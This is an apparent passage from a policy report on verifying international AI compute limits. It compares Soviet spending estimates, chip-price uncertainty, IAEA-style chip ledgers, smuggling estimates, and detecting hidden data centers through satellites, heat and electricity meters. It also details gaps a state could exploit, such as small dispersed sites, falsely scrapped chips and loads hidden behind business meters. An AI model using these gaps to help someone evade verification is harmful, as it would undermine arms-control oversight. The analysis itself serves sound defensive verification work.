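Because the Soviet Union wouldn't disclose its accounts, the CIA made its own estimate of Soviet military spending. Its analysts used what they called the building-block method, in which they estimated how many ships, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had, multiplied each number by a unit cost, and added up the results. For a total in dollars, they used what the same equipment would have cost in the United States. A total in rubles required Soviet prices, which were much harder to find.

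In May 1976 the CIA announced that its ruble estimates of Soviet military spending had been much too low. According to Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the agency raised its estimate for 1975 from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion, an increase of 62% to 76%. Its estimate of the military's share of the Soviet economy rose from less than 8% to between 11% and 13%.

The Soviet forces looked much the same as before. About 90% of the increase in estimated spending came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, and the estimated dollar cost of the forces hardly changed. If the CIA had counted 1,000 tanks at 100,000 rubles each and then learned that they cost 170,000, its estimate of spending on them would have risen by 70% even though the number of tanks had not changed. Congress and the Pentagon nevertheless lost confidence in the estimates, just as better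 intelligence collection was improving the counts of Soviet weapons.

A second large revision went in the other direction. In 1983 the CIA announced that Soviet weapons procurement had been flat since 1976. For most of those seven years it had reported that total military spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year and would continue to. Senior people at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the correction, which came during President Reagan's military buildup. If errors in estimates of AI spending took as long to correct, the corrections would come too late to help anyone stop a 90-day training run.

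Outsiders couldn't easily judge whose estimates of Soviet military spending were right. Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, blames both Soviet secrecy and the CIA's reluctance to reveal its sources and methods. A government that accused a rival of exceeding a spending limit would likewise have to either expose its sources or ask others to take its word.

Estimates of Chinese military spending raise many of the same problems. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, argues that current debates closely mirror those over Soviet spending and that Washington needs to train new economists to make the estimates. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025. A 10% cut of the kind Gromyko proposed would be about $34 billion. The Pentagon's estimate for 2024 spanned a range of $120 billion, so American officials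 would have trouble telling whether Beijing had made the cut.

### From dollars to chips

The CIA counted equipment and used the count to estimate its cost. Someone verifying AI computing from a budget has to work in the other direction, estimating the number of chips from the amount spent. The verifier is in a worse position because a wrong price leads to a wrong chip count, whereas the CIA still had roughly the right number of missiles when it got its prices wrong.

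The research group Epoch AI publishes cost and capacity estimates for large data centers. Its *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents at a total cost of $9.0 billion, or about $45,000 each. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028 at a total cost of $15.0 billion, or about $17,000 each. At those two prices, the Pentagon's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal would buy between 650,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the spy agencies' $9 billion chip request would buy between 200,000 and 540,000.

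Even that range is too narrow, because both prices are averages over older and newer buildings. Epoch's timeline gives running totals, and subtracting each from the next shows how much computing each $3.0 billion building adds.

| Building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | $63,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | $27,000 |
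| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | $9,900 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | $7,500 |

The price of an H100-equivalent falls tenfold in a little over four years, so the AI Arsenal money would buy 390,000 of them at the first building's price and 3.9 million at the fifth building's price.

These figures are estimates, not Google's actual bills. Construction of the last two buildings hadn't begun in May 2026, and every building comes out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch probably multiplied each one's power by a standard price. But the falling price reflects a real change, since newer chips do far more calculation with the same electricity. If Epoch's figures are roughly right, an outsider who knows a data center's cost can roughly estimate its power supply, but would also need to know which chips are inside to estimate its computing capacity.

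The Pentagon would probably get less computing power than Google for the same money. Google designs its own AI chips, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them, and its buildings don't have to meet the security standard for secret intelligence. A Chinese agency that relies on domestic or smuggled chips would pay a different price. The UN's experts wanted special exchange rates for military goods to account for such differences. For AI chips, somebody would have to recalculate the rates with every new generation of chips.

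### What a spending cap would allow

Suppose an agreement capped each state's spending on AI hardware to prevent a training run of 10^27 FLOP. A 90-day run of that size needs about 325,000 H100s, which would cost about $15 billion at Omaha's 2026 average price, $5.4 billion at the projected 2028 average, and $2.4 billion at the price in the fifth building.

A $14 billion cap would prevent the run in 2026, but by 2028 the same sum would buy about 840,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what the run needs. A $5 billion cap, low enough to prevent the run in 2028, would limit each state to buying about 110,000 in 2026, little more than half of what Google already has at this one site. Armed forces that wanted the chips for translation or logistics would object, with good reason.

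The agreement could instead lower the cap every year. To keep computing capacity constant at Omaha's average prices, the cap would have to fall by more than a third annually. Rival governments would have to agree on a forecast of chip prices, and the forecast would favor some of them over others. If prices fell more slowly than forecast, states could buy less computing than the agreement meant to allow, and if prices fell faster, they could buy more without exceeding the cap.

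A slower training run needs fewer chips and therefore less money. A state willing to wait two years needs only about 40,000 H100s, which would cost $1.8 billion in 2026 and around $660 million in 2028. The $800 million that the spy agencies were reprogramming would be enough at the later price. Chips also last for several years, so a state could accumulate several years' worth of purchases while staying under an annual cap.

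Renting is cheaper still. A 90-day run on 325,000 H100s uses about 700 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $1.4 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of buying the hardware. To prevent such a rental, negotiators would have to include cloud contracts in the cap and set it below $1.4 billion. A state that bought its chips instead could then afford only about 31,000 of them.

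### Legislators, inspectors general and auditors

A foreign government that can't see a rival's accounts might hope to rely on people who can, such as members of Congress who read the classified annexes.

Even these members miss some information. In 1994, senators on the intelligence committee complained that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had not properly told them the cost of the headquarters it was building, which was more than $300 million. The building was in plain view near Washington's Dulles airport. A review by the CIA and the Pentagon found no intent to mislead. More recently, Toh and Ayoub found that Congress often does not receive basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how well they work.

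A fully informed committee would still be a poor source for a foreign government. Its members are bound to secrecy, and many of them want their country to have more military computing than its rivals. Chinese officials, for example, would have little reason to believe a US senator's assurance about chips the senator had voted to buy.

Leaks, like the one about the $9 billion request, could also expose a secret training run, since anyone who handled the money might talk. That risk helps deter governments even if no single leak is reliable. But it works far better against a country with a free press, so the United States would give China more assurance than it got back.

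Inspectors general investigate waste and fraud inside US government agencies. They can see secret programs, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. But the president can remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in one night. A foreign government that relied on an inspector general's findings would be relying on an official whom the other side could replace at any time.

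An audit sounds closer to what a verifier needs, because auditors test whether the property in an organization's books exists and whether the books are complete, meaning they include all the property it holds. The Pentagon hasn't passed an audit. Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that it has failed eight times to get a clean opinion, which is an auditor's statement that the accounts are fair and free of major errors. In November 2026 the department said that clean opinions on individual parts of the organization covered about 56% of its assets, the first time they had covered a majority.

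Officials want the whole department to receive a clean audit opinion on its 2028 accounts. They are merging 25 separate audit opinions into eight and loading data from 70 critical systems into one platform, where software can match up the transactions. They have decided not to fix all the old accounting systems first, because comptroller Jules Hurst considers that impossible in two years. They will also stop using the number of "material weaknesses" (flaws in an organization's controls that could let a major error through) as a main measure of progress. The approach may well produce accurate statements for 2028, but a foreign verifier would care more about the controls, because they keep an inventory accurate after the auditors leave.

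The inspector general oversaw the Pentagon's audit for the last time in 2026, and an independent accounting firm is taking over. A private firm has a reputation to protect, which might make its opinion somewhat more credible abroad. But the Pentagon is the firm's client, and the staff who examine secret programs need American security clearances.

The Pentagon could receive a clean audit opinion even if its accounts omitted a very large data center. Auditors look for errors big enough to mislead a reader of the accounts as a whole. The Pentagon has more than $4 trillion in assets, and 1% of that is over $40 billion, more than the AI Arsenal request. Since 2018, federal accounting rules have also allowed agencies to change or move figures in their published statements to protect classified information. Auditors may see the real figures, but a foreign reader can't tell which published figures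 are real.

China's oversight of military spending would reassure Washington even less. The military's auditors report to the Central Military Commission, which also commands the armed forces, and the national legislature has never rejected a defense budget.

Governments could revive the 1955 Soviet idea of letting foreign inspectors see financial records. This might be useful for a declared data center, because inspectors could match invoices against the chips in the racks and ask about any that were missing. It would do little to uncover an undeclared data center, because a government that hid the building would presumably hide the invoices too. Inspectors with access to every military account would also learn secrets unrelated to AI.

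Published budgets are more useful for catching a declaration that is far too low. If a state openly spent $29.5 billion on AI data centers and then declared 100,000 H100-equivalents, that would imply it had paid $295,000 for each, about four times the price in Omaha's oldest building. Other governments could reasonably ask where the rest of the money went. They couldn't ask this about $800 million spent from a secret account, because they wouldn't know about the spending.

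## Counting chips from the factory to the data center

A count of chips doesn't depend on their price, so it avoids the main weakness of working from budgets. The method is ordinary stock-keeping. For a data center, a company or a whole country,

$$\text{expected stock} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{scrapped chips}$$

Inspectors then count the chips on site. Suppose a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 30,000, sends 5,000 to another site and scraps 2,000. It should end the year with 123,000. If inspectors find 120,000, the operator has to explain the missing 3,000.

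Every transfer is recorded twice, as a shipment in the sender's ledger and a receipt in the recipient's. A state that diverts chips in transit must therefore falsify both ledgers, one of which may belong to a foreign company. Scrapping is easier to abuse because it involves only one ledger. A state with a million chips could falsely report 3% of them as broken each year, and after 16 months it would have 40,000 undeclared working chips, enough for a two-year run of 10^27 FLOP. To prevent this, inspectors would have to collect the chips reported as broken.

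### The nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has kept ledgers like this for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how they work. Each facility lists its material by type, quantity, form and exact location, and the agency compares the lists with what its inspectors measure. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero at plants that process powders and liquids, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error.

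The IAEA has two standards for detecting missing nuclear material. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A "timeliness goal" is how soon the agency wants to detect the loss of that amount. The goal is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn it into a weapon.

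Measurement error usually grows in proportion to the amount of material, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. A laboratory that measures 10 kg of plutonium to within 1% could be wrong by 100 grams. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan announced that its older plant at Tokai had come up 206 kg short over about 25 years. It later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kg, which is still seven significant quantities but could have arisen without any theft.

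Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they don't leave residue in pipes and each can carry a serial number. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 40,000 of a million listed chips were missing, checking 75 random serial numbers would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the same number were missing from a list of 20 million, they would need about 1,500 checks for the same chance. But sampling from the list can't detect chips that were never on it.

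The significant quantity for chips depends on the limit that states agree on. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, it is 325,000 H100s if the training run lasts 90 days, or 40,000 if it lasts two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far stricter ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which about 325 H100s could reach in 90 days. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the rule leaves a wide margin, but inspectors would have to look for collections of hardware worth as little as half a million dollars.

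The timeliness goal would have to be shorter than the training run. An annual inventory could miss a 90-day run, but monthly reports backed by quick inspections might catch it in progress.

Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates the near-term feasibility of a chip inventory as low because no international body has the power to demand lists of chips. Data center operators already keep much of this information for their own use.

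### The narrow points in the supply chain

The best place to start a ledger is the factory, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies four stages at which one to three companies dominate, and a monitor could record something different at each.

| Stage | Dominant companies | What a monitor would record |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | Serial number, location and servicing of each machine |
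| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Silicon wafers started and finished, and working processors per wafer |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC | Processors and memory received, and serial numbers of finished chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks made, and the buyer of each batch |

Lithography records show where chips could be made, but not how many. Fabrication records come closer to a count, but as with plutonium accounting, a small percentage error can hide a large quantity. About 60 processors the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, and some of them don't work. A factory that processed 10,000 wafers and understated its share of working processors by five percentage points could hide 30,000 working processors. Manufacturers guard that share closely, so an inspector would have trouble verifying the reported figure.

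Inspectors could check the reported number of chips against the memory records. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a packaging plant received five million stacks and shipped 900,000 H100s, inspectors could ask about the remaining 500,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. Epoch AI already attempts a rough version of this from the outside, estimating how many advanced wafers and how much packaging and memory each major chip designer used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. However, it measures memory in dollars, so price errors again affect the estimate.

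Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication until it is installed in a monitored data center, treat any transfer outside the system as forbidden, and halt production at factories that nobody can track. They expect this to be technically sufficient today because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. The argument is persuasive for new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers, partly because a state could spread one training run over many small sites.

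But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The companies in the table are Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American. Chinese officials would reasonably ask whether these companies had left a special order for the Pentagon off their books, and they would want their own monitors in the factories. The scheme also covers only specialized AI chips, so it would miss LineShine, which uses general-purpose processors.

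### The opening balance

A ledger of factory output that began when an agreement took effect would miss the millions of chips states already have. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI, put the existing world stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Another 1.12 million went to China, and the remaining 3.36 million went to other owners, some of them unknown. They think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

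The "chips" in these figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch's total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million in that unit. Inspectors count physical chips, but a limit on training applies to computing capacity, so a ledger needs to record each chip's model as well as its serial number.

Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch had traced only 15% of the total, or about three million H100-equivalents, to identified data centers. It was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more.

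The total has certainly grown since. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the world's stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips, equivalent to two million H100s. Epoch also used customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

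The IAEA has had trouble with opening balances too. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. When the agency analyzed samples from the plant, it found chemical signs of several batches from different years, so the declaration couldn't be complete. Chips leave no such residue, so if a state removes 50,000 of them from a building before inspectors arrive, the inspectors can learn very little from the empty room about where the chips went.

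### What a 1% error could hide

A world ledger that was 99% accurate could still miss about 200,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. That is three-fifths of the chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, or enough for five separate two-year runs of the same size. It is also enough to repeat the largest training run Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would need 163,000 H100s for 90 days.

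Public counts are far less than 99% accurate. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and its totals still include retired chips.

A good part of the stock is also in transit or storage at any time. Assuming that chips take three months to go into service, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating. The other four million would be enough for twelve 90-day runs. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China.

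An official ledger would be much more accurate than Epoch's count, which relies on company earnings, press reports and analysts' estimates. Nvidia knows exactly how many chips it ships, but not always where they go after the first buyer. The permissible error also shrinks every year. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model to a third, the chips missed by a 1% error could train almost eight times as many such models as the year before.

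### Smuggled chips

Smuggling can make a ledger wrong even when the manufacturer's records are sound. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. Nuclear inspectors would call this "material unaccounted for". The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

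The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It based this figure on two estimates. For the first, it took the nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the estimated volume each handled, which gave a median of 700,000.

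These estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on numbers that nobody has measured. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had most likely detected about a quarter of the diverted computing, basing that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, equivalent to four 90-day training runs. Epoch AI notes that an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range nearly as wide.

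Customs records offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third place, but this gap is large. At the prices in the biggest smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

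*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces other restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities, some of which do research for the armed forces. To join a chip ledger, China would have to list chips that entered the country in violation of American law, and their serial numbers would help the United States find the smugglers. China would therefore probably want an amnesty before joining.

### Chips made in China

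Monitors at TSMC would not see the chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei, though the quantities are small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. If it can use only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

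A small share can still be a lot of chips. If Nvidia shipped 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, 3% would be 300,000, nearly enough for the 90-day run. Monitoring foreign memory makers would help bound Huawei's output, but only loosely, because Huawei also uses stockpiled and smuggled memory. A tight bound would require monitors inside Chinese factories, who would also learn how well China is coping with American sanctions.

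### Contractors and clouds

Epoch AI's ownership count is a poor measure of what a government controls. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so the hardware behind the CIA's classified cloud would count as Amazon's. The American national laboratories, including Los Alamos, fall under "other". The "China" category covers purchases by Chinese companies and doesn't count the army separately.

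If the agreement covers every chip in a country, the American list would include Amazon's chips whether the customer was a bank or the NSA, and it would include contractors' chips too. The list couldn't show how many chips the state was using on a given day. Renting abroad is harder to handle, because the chips appear on the host country's list while another state uses them.

### Serial numbers without addresses

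A state could report the serial numbers of its secret chips without saying where they are. A verifier could still check that all new chips had been reported, mainly by matching the factory's list against the lists from all the states. Each chip should appear on exactly one state's list, and a chip that appears on none is a warning sign.

The state could also commit itself to the chips' locations without disclosing them. For each chip, it would run a record containing the serial number, the site and a long random number through a hash function, which produces a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the record, and any later change to the record would change the code. The state would hand over the codes at the start and reveal individual records only when inspectors were entitled to see them.

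The list would still reveal how many chips the state had and their generation, facts that intelligence agencies have reasons to hide. A block of 20,000 consecutive serial numbers delivered in one week would suggest a single large site. The supplier's delivery records could reveal the site's address, unless the chips went first to a military depot that served many sites.

Inspectors could also use the depot for physical checks. They would pick chip serial numbers at random, and the state would have a few days to bring in the servers containing those chips. The checks would confirm that the state still had the chips, and the total number would put an upper limit on what its secret sites could train. They wouldn't show what the chips had been doing, since the state could remove a server from a forbidden training run, bring it to the depot and return it to the run afterward.

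## Finding undeclared data centers from outside

Chips that a state has kept out of all records still need a building, electricity, cooling and people to repair them. Other governments can look for all of these without entering the site. Their chances of finding it depend mostly on its size and on whether the state that owns it also controls the evidence.

### Cooling towers, generators and substations

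Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and a close look at the images is usually enough to distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse. The data center has cooling units with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls, as well as rows of backup diesel generators beside the building and a substation that brings in power.

Counting the fans also gives a rough idea of how much computing is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model that estimates cooling capacity from the type, number and size of the cooling units, and then estimates the power of the equipment they cool. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated its cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the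 true value.

The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, so the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips and have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling towers but only about 2,000 square meters of floor. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building that small looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100s would probably use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

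The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built an image classifier in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Parshall uses the same figure but took it from Koopmanschap and Barten, so he doesn't independently confirm it. Intelligence agencies have better images and may well do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state is trying to hide its data centers, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

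Recognizing a data center in a satellite image is much easier than finding one in a large country. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, considers satellite images good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Its example is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024, five months before the company Khazna announced the project, show two fenced construction yards, but an analyst at the time would have had little reason to suspect a data center. Once the location was public, analysts could use images to check the company's claims. Khazna reported in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations.

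Epoch AI has the best public record of known sites. In November 2025 its database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The share had reached 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and was 46% on December 3. The database now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment, most of them in the United States. A small nonprofit tripled its coverage in about a year, so much of the missing capacity is probably unlisted only because nobody has looked for it yet.

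Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news reports and permits. A secret program would try to produce none of these, so 46% is not the chance of finding a secret site. The estimate is also uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so Epoch AI could be missing anywhere from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's capacity.

### Why small violations escape first

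Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Monitors can track chips individually, so a lower limit adds to their work but doesn't make tracking unworkable. But smaller hidden sites are harder to recognize, and a larger number of ordinary buildings resemble them. By one estimate they cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW, while somewhere from 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW.

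More efficient chips make undeclared data centers harder to find, because satellites can detect a site's cooling equipment but not how much computing it does. Epoch AI's figures for Omaha imply about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt in the building that opened in April 2024 and about 5,000 in the one due in July 2028. A 10 MW site could therefore hold 5,000 H100-equivalents of the older chips or 50,000 of the newer ones. Parshall estimates that a two-year training run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents, so by 2028 the run could fit in a building that satellites can't reliably detect. The state would need the latest chips, though, and those are the easiest to trace from the factory. Better algorithms also help the state, because a given model needs fewer chips every year.

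### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a 32 MW data center has to get rid of about 32 MW of heat day and night. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because so much heat is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart add that a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, while most buildings warm up and cool down.

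Commercial infrared satellites are getting sharper. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish objects about 3.5 meters across. The Federation of American Scientists expects this resolution to show useful details of data centers, but lists the idea as future research. None of these sources gives a minimum size at which the method works. Heat also doesn't reveal what a building is for, since a foundry or chemical plant can run hot around the clock.

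Underwater data centers would release their heat into the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) find that satellites probably couldn't detect that heat except in shallow, calm water. They still consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised industrial building, because repairs would be very difficult and laying the cables would require one of only about 60 specialized ships worldwide, whose movements outsiders can follow.

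Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China was never a member. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help with underground sites, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

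### What electricity records can reveal

A state could also spread a training run over many small sites instead of building one conspicuous data center. Each site would train its own copy of the model and periodically exchange updates with the others, so the sites wouldn't need connections as fast as those inside a normal data center. Parshall asks whether the electricity grid could reveal such sites, starting with a site of 16 H100s, the most that the treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

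Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s draw 32 MW, including cooling, which is 1.6 kW per chip. Sixteen chips therefore draw about 26 kW, as much as about 20 American households.

A 26 kW load is far too large for a home's meter, so Parshall looks at businesses. He uses two numbers that ordinary meters already provide, the average load and the load factor, which is the average divided by the peak. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of around 0.5, whereas a training site runs constantly, so its load factor is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A training site with its own meter would therefore be easy to pick out. Running it only half the time would make it look more normal, but the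 state would then need twice as many chips.

Power companies already find illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and used smart meters to look for suspicious patterns. It reported cutting theft by more than 80%. Smart meters probably account for most of that reduction, since the network comparison began late in the campaign. The comparison also detects only stolen power, and a government could easily pay for the electricity its data centers use.

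Faster measurements could detect the training itself, because the chips' power use rises and falls with each training step, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall tested. He added recordings of real training jobs to measurements from the Caltech campus. When a 16-chip site drew power from only one of the grid's three phases, the separate wires that share the load, detectors found it in nearly every hour. When it drew evenly from all three, they mostly missed the pulse. Ordinary meters would miss it because they store a reading only every 15 minutes or so. False alarms would also be a serious problem. The United States has about 200,000 local distribution lines, so one false alarm per line per day would add up to six million a month.

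A training site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the site if it used less than a fifth of the business's average load. On that assumption, about 235,000 places in the United States could each hide 16 chips. Fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048 chips, which draw 3.3 MW, and only about 50 industrial sites could hide 20,000. Meter data can't show which of these places have a training site, so inspectors would have to visit some of them.

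### How many places to inspect

Suppose there are *N* candidate sites, *S* of which contain hidden chips, and inspectors choose *k* of them at random. Let *d* be the chance that a visit to the right place finds the chips. Each hidden site then escapes with probability 1 − *dk/N*, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *dk/N*)^*S*. If inspectors want a chance *g* of finding at least one, the number of inspections they need is

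$$k = \frac{N\left[1-(1-g)^{1/S}\right]}{d}$$

With 1,000 candidate sites and inspectors who never miss anything, a 95% chance of finding at least one site with hidden chips takes 950 inspections if there is one such site and about 260 if there are ten. A 50% chance, which may be enough to deter a cautious government, takes 500 inspections for one hidden site and 67 for ten.

Arms control treaties have never allowed inspections on this scale. New START allowed at most 18 a year, which would be 36 during a two-year training run. With 1,000 candidate sites, 36 inspections would have a 3.6% chance of finding a single hidden site and about a 31% chance of finding at least one of ten. To have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden site, inspectors would have to narrow the list to about 38 places. Satellites and other outside evidence are therefore useful even when they can't identify the right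 building, because each building they rule out raises the chance that inspectors will find a hidden site.

Parshall applies the formula to a two-year run in the United States, aiming for a 95% chance of finding at least one site.

| Training run | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 inspections a year | 2 sites, 8,239 a year | 1 site, 329 a year |
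| 10^26 FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 a year | 18 sites, 1,627 a year | 1 site, 329 a year |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 a year | 174 sites, 181 a year | 12 sites, 77 a year |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. If the state splits a run into smaller pieces, it has more places to hide each one, but it also has to hide more of them. Parshall considers most of these numbers manageable, since the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

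These figures are optimistic in several ways, as he acknowledges in his appendices. The table assumes that inspectors know how many chips each site has. If they don't, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 6,748 inspections a year, and a 10^25 FLOP run takes almost 40,000. The table also assumes that meter data catch every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power, but the simplest screening method he tested missed 17% to 26% of sites that used between a fifth and all of their host's power. Accounting for the missed sites roughly doubles the number of inspections. If inspectors in the right building find the chips only half the time, the number doubles again for a run spread over many sites. The effect is larger for a single hidden site, because inspectors may have to return to every candidate several times. With 1,000 candidates, they would need about 4,400 visits.

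### When the other side owns the grid

Parshall's results apply to a government looking for secret training by private companies in its own country. He assumes that the meter readings are accurate and leaves off-grid power for later work. If the government itself is hiding the chips, the power company may be helping it, and foreign inspectors could be working from altered readings.

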